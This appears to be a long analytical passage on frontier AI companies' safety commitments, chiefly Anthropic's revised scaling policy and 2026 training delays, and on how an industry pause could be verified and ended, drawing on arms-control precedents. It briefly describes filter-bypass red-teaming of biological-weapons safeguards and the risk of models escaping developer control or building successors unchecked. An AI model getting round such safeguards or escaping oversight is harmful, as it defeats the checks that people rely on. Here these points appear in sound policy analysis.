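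Anthropic kept that promise. It was unsure whether the trigger had been met, and acted as if it had. Theorists worry that a promisor that judges its own trigger will always ask for another test instead. The policy had also sped up the work, because staff knew they would need better filters before they could launch. However, Anthropic says it could put ASL-3 in place "at reasonable costs", so this case did not test whether it would make a large sacrifice.

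Meanwhile, Anthropic was changing other requirements, sometimes just before they would have applied. The dates in the table come from the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and from its web page on the policy.

| Date of change | Earlier requirement | New requirement | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Test models every three months | Every six months | Anthropic had just finished a round of tests three days late |
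| 15 October 2024 | Design tests to give the sixfold warning | An informal estimate | Its tests in one area had not been designed to do this |
| 31 March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level before developing a model at the current one | Dropped | Seven weeks before it released its first ASL-3 model |
| 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security must stop most insiders from stealing weights | No need to stop sophisticated insiders, or any insiders working for a state | Eight days before the same release |
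| 24 February 2026 | Write a safety case once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Dropped, with a higher threshold in its place | Two weeks after Anthropic said this was becoming hard to rule out |

Anthropic gave reasons for most of these changes. It argued, for example, that few employees could steal a model's weights, and that people who wanted help with weapons were more likely to get it by tricking the filters. Both claims are plausible, but they were presumably as true when Anthropic wrote the stricter rule. The company also added some requirements over the same period, including thresholds for models that speed up AI research.

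The March 2025 change attracted the most criticism. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released a model it classed as risky without meeting requirements it had earlier promised to meet. Anthropic had disclosed the change in the policy's changelog but not in the summary on its web page, which mentions only the looser commitment that replaced the original. In this report's terms, the promise was *withdrawn*, but very late, since Anthropic had probably begun training the model by then.

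None of these changes alone made much difference to anyone's safety, but they show how easily a company can change a promise it made to nobody in particular. To leave the ABM Treaty, the United States had to give Russia six months' notice and state its reasons, while Anthropic only had to publish a new version of its policy by the day it took effect.

### Seoul and the clauses about competitors

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made a similar promise to governments, and four more signed later. Each company promised to set thresholds at which the risks from its models would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies also agreed to publish their policies by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

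Anyone could check whether signatories met the deadline, and many did not. Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with such policies in early 2026, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published one a year after the deadline. The promise to stop is harder to judge because each company sets its own thresholds. In August 2025, sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

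OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Under OpenAI's April 2025 version, a model with "high" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "high" capability in biology without firm evidence that it did, much as Anthropic had done with its own model two months earlier. These two competitors each judged whether their own trigger had been met, and both chose the cautious reading when the safeguards were ready and affordable.

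All three companies gave themselves a way out if their rivals were less careful.

| Policy | When the company may do less |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic, 2024 | When a rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Possibly, if other developers do not adopt similar measures |
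| OpenAI, 2025 | When a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

These clauses resemble a promise conditional on no defence, in which a government limits its weapons only while its opponent shows restraint. OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check because it depends on a public release. OpenAI also promised to confirm that the danger had grown before making any change, to announce the change, and to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind attached no such conditions. Anthropic's 2024 clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the company's commitment to pause was unconditional. Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

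None of the policies has impressed outside graders. In July 2025, a panel of experts convened by the Future of Life Institute graded seven developers. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of systems as capable as people. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, but its panel graded the companies partly against their own stated ambitions.

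### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the commitment to pause. Since 2024 it had committed to strict safeguards by default, but reserved the right to weaken them if rivals did not adopt similar ones. It now promised a lower level of protection regardless of what others did, and would go further only in certain circumstances.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the company's own plans, such as keeping at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations alone. The company had previously promised security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model, but Version 3.0 moves this to the recommendations.

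Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with three things. It would publish a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of dated goals that it calls public but not binding. Every three to six months, it would also publish a *Risk Report* explaining how dangerous it thought its models were and why it was going ahead. Finally, it made commitments that depend on its competitors. These apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams.

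| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All rivals with such models clearly have strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

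The table leaves out a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that situation, which worries critics of AI companies more than any other. The company admits that its evidence about rivals will usually be poor, so it will often be unable to show that the first two situations apply.

### The company's reasons and the replies

Anthropic mainly argued that one company cannot make the world safe by pausing. If a careful developer paused while others continued, it said, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen". It was withdrawing the promise because it expected competition to make the promise too hard to keep later.

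It also said that the triggers had turned out to be ambiguous. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Missile defence has a similar problem, since opponents can improve their decoys while testers are still evaluating an interceptor.

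A third reason was that some safeguards might be impossible for a company to build. The research institute RAND has a five-step scale for the security of AI models and judged the top step "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to accept it. They argue that Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise openly. Using the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little to the danger, whether or not that was true. They preferred that Anthropic be honest about a promise they had never expected it to keep.

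They still saw real losses. Releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and perhaps brought in regulators. A pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. A report in which the company admits to high risks and explains why it is going ahead will not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness, and pointed out that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

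*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a more critical commentary, objects that the company can change the policy at any time, so that "the central principle is trust". That was just as true of the earlier versions, which Anthropic changed four times, counting the v3 rewrite. But the 2023 policy had more firm statements than the rewrite does, so readers could more easily compare what Anthropic did with what it had said it would do.

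The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic has not renounced. Companies that made those commitments promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds, with no exception for competition. Anthropic could answer that it can change its thresholds, but then the Seoul promise restrains it very little.

Anthropic has so far done what it said it would on the new goals. By April 2026 it had launched its experimental security projects and finished an internal study of how long it keeps user data. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it met another goal almost three months early. It built an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters, and judged that the system did better than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. These goals took substantial work, but Anthropic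 chose ones it thought achievable and assessed its own results.

The Risk Reports give outsiders more to dispute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misbehaving models into numbered claims, including that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and has a section on its limitations. The company's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the reasoning is good enough. The board and a separate group of trustees must also approve if Anthropic relies on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway.

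Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February, but none of the revisions restored the commitment to pause. In April it added that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require a pause. Later that month it gave the trustees power to ask for outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, requires the company to disclose in general terms when it removes material from a public report.

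### The threshold Anthropic has now met

Two of these revisions changed the threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. Such systems could bring about all the other dangers sooner, because models would improve faster than people could test them. The February threshold was a model that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, in one year.

Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' output, which might speed up progress by much less. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning. Version 3.4 gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would mean achieving two such years' gains in one year, an 81-fold gain. In July the company added that steady or slowing progress would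 not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In early November 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 5 November METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on unusually close access to the company. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain.

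The next day, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the removed material, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold already seemed to have been crossed. Four days later, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold by itself.

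Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold defined in almost the same terms. Reaching it would have required Anthropic to have security able to resist theft by governments, and to pause if that security was not ready. Anthropic withdrew that promise less than nine months before it declared the condition met. It is now committed to a set of safety projects, close monitoring of its own AI development, and Risk Reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. It would have to delay only if it were clearly ahead or all its close rivals had strong safeguards.

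This offers supporters of the rewrite some encouragement. Anthropic had said that attaching a pause to a threshold gave it a reason not to admit reaching one. After removing the pause, it declared the threshold met based on a forecast, without waiting for proof. However, companies that mislead investors in a share sale can face heavy penalties, so its lawyers may have influenced the declaration as much as its safety policy did.

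METR's experience also shows that inspection can expose companies' secrets, not just governments'. The assessors saw enough evidence to form a view, but the public has to take much of that view on trust because publishing the evidence would have shown competitors how to speed up their own research.

### Three delays in November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was holding back in several ways its policy did not require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that developers should slow down enough to get through the coming period safely.

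Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had reached, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

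Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until its misuse filters improved. Amodei wrote that the filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. The release pause has no end date. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) mistakenly applied the other measure's six weeks to it.

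The company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would extend this wait to perhaps 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to stop AI systems from building their own successors faster than people can follow.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gave estimates of how much any of this slows AI development. The estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown.

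| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all office work |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, set by law | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months, before the same two points |

A 42-day delay in training is estimated to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods in the meantime and much of that work will go into the model when training starts. Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day figure is slightly too low, and all the estimates are very uncertain. They also don't measure progress on the delay's stated purpose, which was to improve security and alignment before the new model existed. Six extra weeks of that work could be worthwhile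 even if dangerous capabilities arrived only days later.

Critics thought the 14-day wait was almost worthless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that AI might need six more generations of Claude once it began improving itself in earnest, in which case the waits would total twelve weeks.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened, although there were rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in codebreaking. Anthropic may be sacrificing more by reassigning staff, which got less attention. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work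 and was moving more than 100 others, mostly from the teams that build its models.

The delays complicate the case against the February rewrite. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, even with a promise to do so. Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic held back both a training run and its new releases. Russia likewise stayed in START I after the condition for its release from the treaty was met, and the United States kept its halt on nuclear testing. But a six-week delay is short, and it is not the same as stopping until the safeguards are ready.

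### What outsiders can check

| Step | What ends it | Who decides | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | Enough progress on security and alignment, in January at the earliest | Anthropic | The announced date, but not the standard or the start of training |
| Release pause | Good enough misuse filters | Anthropic | Whether new models come out, but not whether the filters justify it |
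| 14-day wait | The passing of 14 days after training | The calendar, once Anthropic decides that a model advances the frontier | Very little, unless they have access inside the company |

The 14-day wait is the only promise whose trigger doesn't depend on judging whether a safeguard works. But the public cannot see when Anthropic finishes training a model or what its researchers do with it the following week. METR and other evaluators now have what Amodei calls "employee-like access", so in principle they could check both things from the company's records. They could not determine whether a model advances the frontier, because Anthropic has not published a definition of that.

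The public can easily tell whether the release pause is still in effect, because a new frontier model on general sale would end it. It will be much harder to judge whether Anthropic ended the pause for the promised reason. The company has not said how many attacks the filters must stop, or who besides itself must be satisfied that they work. NIH, by contrast, certified Curtiss's weakened bacteria against a numerical standard it had already published.

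## What the record implies for an AI pause that waits for safeguards

Anthropic alone will decide when its misuse filters are good enough to end its pause on releases. People who want the whole industry to slow down or stop have proposed other conditions, most of which would be just as hard to check.

### What each proposal is waiting for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories stopped. The letter asked developers to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. The signatories also wanted powerful systems to be developed only once people were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable, but they did not say who had to be confident.

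In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter statement against building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. Its signatories wanted a ban until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. They did not say how to measure either.

Researchers have since drafted treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that several well-known models of 2025 exceeded. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and some AI research would stop too. A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement and might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had years of success behind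 them, experts agreed that their methods worked, and the world had strong controls on misuse and a single monitored project to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues leave the details open and want governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) focuses on how such an agreement should end. Finke proposes limiting computing power for five years while a new organisation writes the conditions for relaxing the limit. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it expire.

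Amodei rejects a pause. In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed putting outside evaluators inside companies, then agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. In November he outlined a law. According to passages that Lifland quotes, it would impose the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, and let the government block a model that had reached a dangerous capability without matching improvements in safety and security. This blocking rule is close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would also bind Anthropic's American rivals.

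On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies agreed to use independent auditors and to try to stop their systems from hacking into others (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also lists internal controls and board oversight. None of these commitments requires a company to hold back an AI system.

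| Proposal | What developers would stop | What would end the restraint | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | At least six months, then confidence about effects and risks | Not stated |
| Statement of October 2025 | Building superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Not stated |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Large training runs and some research | Proven alignment methods, misuse controls, a monitored global project | A council led by the US and China |
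| Finke's treaty | Training above a computing limit | Conditions written during the first five years | Member governments |
| Amodei's law | Using a new model at once to build the next; training or releasing models that lack safeguards | 60 to 90 days for the first; matching safeguards for the second | A government agency |
| White House accord | Nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### The restraint comes first

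In most of the arms promises, the government kept its weapons until the defence or the substitute arrived. The Pentagon, for example, kept its landmines in depots while it looked for alternatives. In an AI pause, developers would instead give up the next generation of models first and resume when safeguards were ready, so any delay in the safeguards would also delay the models.

The incentives also reverse, because a company that wants to train its next model has reason to say that the safeguard is ready, while an army that wants to keep its mines has reason to say that the substitute is not. The closest precedents are therefore the gene-splicing pause, the halt in nuclear testing and the pauses in virus research, where people also stopped first. Treaties give less guidance. Finke examined how eight international agreements end, including the ABM Treaty and START, and found that they mostly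 deal with a member that wants to leave and that none set specific criteria for ending the whole agreement.

A pause could fail by ending too early, on a weak finding that the safeguards work. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects this if companies must persuade auditors that each new model is safe. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the auditors would have to rely on judgement under heavy pressure to approve. Westover thinks companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". The American pause in virus research ended somewhat like this in 2017, with a review panel that examined few projects.

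Repeated applications make an early end to the pause more likely, because a single wrong approval is enough to end it. Suppose that a panel has a 10 percent chance of wrongly passing inadequate safeguards each time it reviews them. If companies can apply every three months, the chance of at least one wrong pass within two years is 57 percent. If they can apply every six months, it is 34 percent. The calculation treats each review as a fresh chance of error, which overstates the risk if the panel remembers why it refused last time.

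A pause could also go on for ever if the standard for safeguards kept rising. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably frighten investors into an "AI winter", a long collapse in funding, and restarting would be hard. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this risk is low because people would be unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She also considers the harm from stopping too much tiny compared with the harm from stopping too little.

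The smallpox case is the best evidence that standards can keep rising, since each scientific advance brought a further condition for destroying the virus. But every postponement let the United States and Russia keep stocks they already had. A rising AI standard would cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal, and they would fight it. The halt in nuclear testing has lasted 34 years, and the virus pause of 2025 lasted past its deadline, but neither faced an industry with much to gain from ending it. For an AI pause, ending early therefore seems a greater danger than a standard that keeps rising, at least until some disaster turns voters and investors against the companies.

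### How far the comparison holds

Governments made the weapons promises, and no court could force them to keep their word. Most AI developers are private companies, which a government can force to obey a law. Within one country, a legal pause would therefore not depend on each company's goodwill, and the commitment problem that Fearon described is much smaller. Between the United States and China, that problem remains in full. Without a law, companies may also find it hard to agree on a pause, and Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

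A less encouraging difference is that governments pay to keep missiles, while companies hope to sell AI models to almost everyone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race, and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, even if Amodei is sincere. The promises in the historical cases lasted best when keeping them meant giving up little on the day they fell due, and a pause on AI would mean giving up more as the models it held back became more valuable.

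Companies could hold that cost down by continuing to sell the models they already have, as Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow, and by giving their researchers other work, as the stewardship programme did for American weapons scientists after nuclear testing stopped. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests moving staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. Anthropic has begun to do this on a smaller scale. However, the US government paid the weapons laboratories billions of dollars a year whether or not they tested anything.

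AI also changes faster than missiles do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If a treaty fixed its limit at 10²⁴ operations, a training run at that limit five years later would be equivalent to one 243 (3⁵) times as large today. To hold capability steady, governments would have to lower the limit every year, and after a little over four years it would fall below 10²², where monitoring begins under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose. For this reason, that treaty would restrict research as well as computing. Finke accepts that a limit on computing alone would not stop progress.

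The estimate of threefold progress may already be too low. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A safeguard that takes three years to test might therefore be ready only after the models it was designed for are obsolete.

The difference that most divides advocates of restraint is that research on safeguards may need the models that a pause would forbid. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He writes that studying the dangers of advanced AI on them would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two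 with them could greatly reduce the danger.

There is some evidence that current models are useful. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and its models did much of the finding, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. But this supports a pause that leaves existing models in use at least as well as it supports building new ones. Scher and colleagues doubt that more capable systems would solve the problem, because early ones might not be able to handle the hardest parts of alignment, and any that were strong enough to do so might be dangerous themselves.

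Smallpox researchers made the same kind of argument for keeping the virus. They were partly right at first, but people kept making the argument after most of the research that needed the virus had ended. Amodei may be right that researchers needed better models than those of 2023, but someone will have to ask again, for each new model, what researchers can learn from it that they cannot learn from the last one.

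The similarities are mostly discouraging. Experts dispute the tests in both fields, partly because they have to guess how an adversary will behave. Fear of rivals deters anyone from acting alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of AI companies, acknowledges this and asks the US government to support the development of tools for slowing the whole field. The employees wrote that such tools did not yet exist. Those who make the promises also still judge themselves, as Anthropic does with its delays.

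### Could anyone verify a pause?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that no agreement with China could work because American courts would enforce it on American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They expect China to favour controls both for that reason and because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They cite as precedents Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which other countries knew about and did not punish, and the Soviet record on nuclear treaties.

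Dodge and Hochberg also think that inspectors would have nothing to count with AI. The same model can write a legal brief and then help with a fraudulent email, "with no inspectable change in inventory". Existing chip controls already leak. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with misrepresenting where servers were going, and a review of tender documents found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China as much of the technology as it can and to develop its own as fast as possible.

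Scher and colleagues answer this sort of objection with a plan for tracking hardware. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised, expensive chips, and few companies can make them. Intelligence agencies would locate existing chips by following supply chains and power consumption, with help from whistleblowers and inspections. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored building. Monitoring research would be harder, but Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and look for signs of forbidden work.

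Each side's case has a weakness. Dodge and Hochberg want to deny chips to China, which requires the United States to know where the chips go. If smuggling is bad enough to ruin a treaty, it will also damage their policy, though denial can tolerate more smuggling because it needs only to keep China behind. Scher and colleagues concede that their inspections could leak sensitive information. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between inspection and secrecy in arms control, and METR encountered it at Anthropic.

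The Soviet record contains evidence for both arguments. The United States spotted the illegal Krasnoyarsk radar while it was being built, but the large Soviet biological weapons programme continued in laboratories for years. A huge data centre resembles the radar because it is big, fixed in place and uses a lot of electricity, while a small team improving training methods is more like the laboratories. An agreement could probably enforce limits on the size of training runs for a while, but it would become less reliable each year if forbidden research continued.

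Timing also affects whether a rival would believe in a pause. Westover argues that a company's promise to stop later, once things become dangerous, is hard to trust, whereas a company that stops now visibly gives something up. Lifland would have the United States pause first and then try to negotiate with China, resuming slowly if China seemed determined to keep racing. Such a pause might help China less than it seems. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that Chinese companies learn from American models and can steal American methods, so a slower American frontier would slow them down too.

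### Rewriting a vague condition

Suppose several governments and the main AI companies sign this promise: "Developers will not train more capable models until safeguards are adequate." The word "adequate" has all the faults of "suitable alternatives" in the American landmine pledge. The version below deals with one danger, that people will use AI to make biological weapons, and its numbers are all illustrative.

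> Members will not use more computing power to train a model than they have used for their largest model so far. Anyone may try to defeat the safeguards on an existing model for 60 days, and the safeguards pass if nobody gets full answers to more than one of ten questions that stand in for weapons work. Five judges, all experts whom no developer employs or pays, run the test, and four of them must agree on a pass. A pass doubles the limit on computing power. The judges repeat the test every six months, starting on 1 July 2027. If fewer than four judges agree, the limit stays. After four reviews in a row without a pass, the limit ends unless the governments vote to renew it. If the judges confirm that an outside developer has exceeded the limit, members may match that developer after four months' notice, but they may not go further and must keep their existing safeguards.

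**The test** is modeled on the gene-splicing rules. Because those rules set a numerical standard, Curtiss knew what he had to achieve and others could tell when he had done it. An open challenge is important because a closed one can make safeguards look stronger than they are. Finke describes a study in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

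Even a clear limit can be abandoned, as the Pentagon's 1 percent limit on unexploded bomblets was. The test would also use existing models, although the worry is about future ones. American senators had a similar worry about the substitute for nuclear testing. Doubling the limit after each pass reduces this problem, because the judges would test each new model's safeguards before allowing a larger one, but a doubling could still produce an unpleasant surprise.

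When the danger is that a model will escape its developers' control, the evidence is even thinner. Some researchers hope to explain a model's behaviour fully by identifying all the concepts it uses, but Finke notes that there is no agreed way to turn this into a precise test. For that danger, Finke's plan to impose the limit first and give an organisation several years to write the condition may be more honest.

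The gene-splicing case also supports using **outside judges**, since NIH certified the weakened bacteria without doing the experiments itself. Smallpox shows what can go wrong when the judge needs the agreement of the countries holding the virus. If approval takes four votes out of five, no single judge has a veto. When the safeguards are good and each judge has an 80 percent chance of recognising that, all five will approve them only 33 percent of the time, but at least four will do so 74 percent of the time. Those figures assume that the judges err independently, and judges who read the same evidence often won't.

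One clear success is weak evidence, and the nuclear testing halt complicates the lesson because it survived even though the weapons laboratories judged their own warheads every year. But the laboratories earned their money from the alternative to testing, while AI companies would earn theirs from ending the pause. It would also help if passing a safeguards assessment did not protect a company that later caused harm. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval Amodei's view that companies that comply with AI law should remain liable for damage they cause through carelessness. That liability would give a company some reason of its own to distrust a pass it might have received by luck.

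**Review dates** have some support from the landmine cases. Finland and the United States each met a deadline they had set, but each already had the money or the substitute when it chose the date. WHO's members repeatedly set dates for destroying the remaining smallpox virus stocks and postponed the decision each time, so a date probably does little unless the agreement also specifies what happens when it arrives.

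**The default** draws on two cases. Its first half follows the American arrangement on nuclear testing, which kept the restraint in place while experts argued about whether stewardship worked. Its second half is a response to the smallpox case, where another delay required no vote. Under this clause, governments that wanted the pause to continue after two years would have to say so publicly.

Whether the limit should continue by default is debatable. If ending it too early could be catastrophic and ending it too late merely expensive, as Katja Grace believes, it should continue until governments vote to end it. Companies would then have to persuade governments to lift the limit, instead of waiting for disagreement among them to let it lapse. Someone who expects a long pause to destroy the industry would want it to expire sooner. The earlier cases cannot settle this, because none offers a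 good measure of the harm either mistake would do. The testing halt may also have lasted for reasons other than its default, such as the end of the Cold War.

**The rule for rivals** resembles the 1992 American law that would have let nuclear testing resume if another country tested, a trigger that was easy to check. Russia's moratorium on medium-range missiles is the example to avoid, because Russia and NATO never agreed on who broke the restraint first. Irving argues for a pause that ends if it does not lead others to pause, but warns that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing. The clause therefore leaves the judges to decide whether rivals have paused.

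Letting members match a rival without overtaking it is meant to prevent one breach from starting a new race. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt and then resume in a worse position. The matching rule partly answers this objection, because members would fall somewhat behind but could begin catching up within months.

Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. This suits a newcomer that has just acquired chips and must still build a data centre for them. It suits China less well, because a Chinese company with a data centre already running could use the notice period to pull further ahead. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, but nobody could build a national missile defence in that time.

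The historical evidence for restraint after a rival's breach is also weaker than it looks. The United States kept its halt on nuclear testing after India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and Russia stayed in START I after the United States left the ABM Treaty, but both gave up little by doing so. A company that kept to an AI pause after a rival broke it could start losing customers to the rival's better model within weeks.
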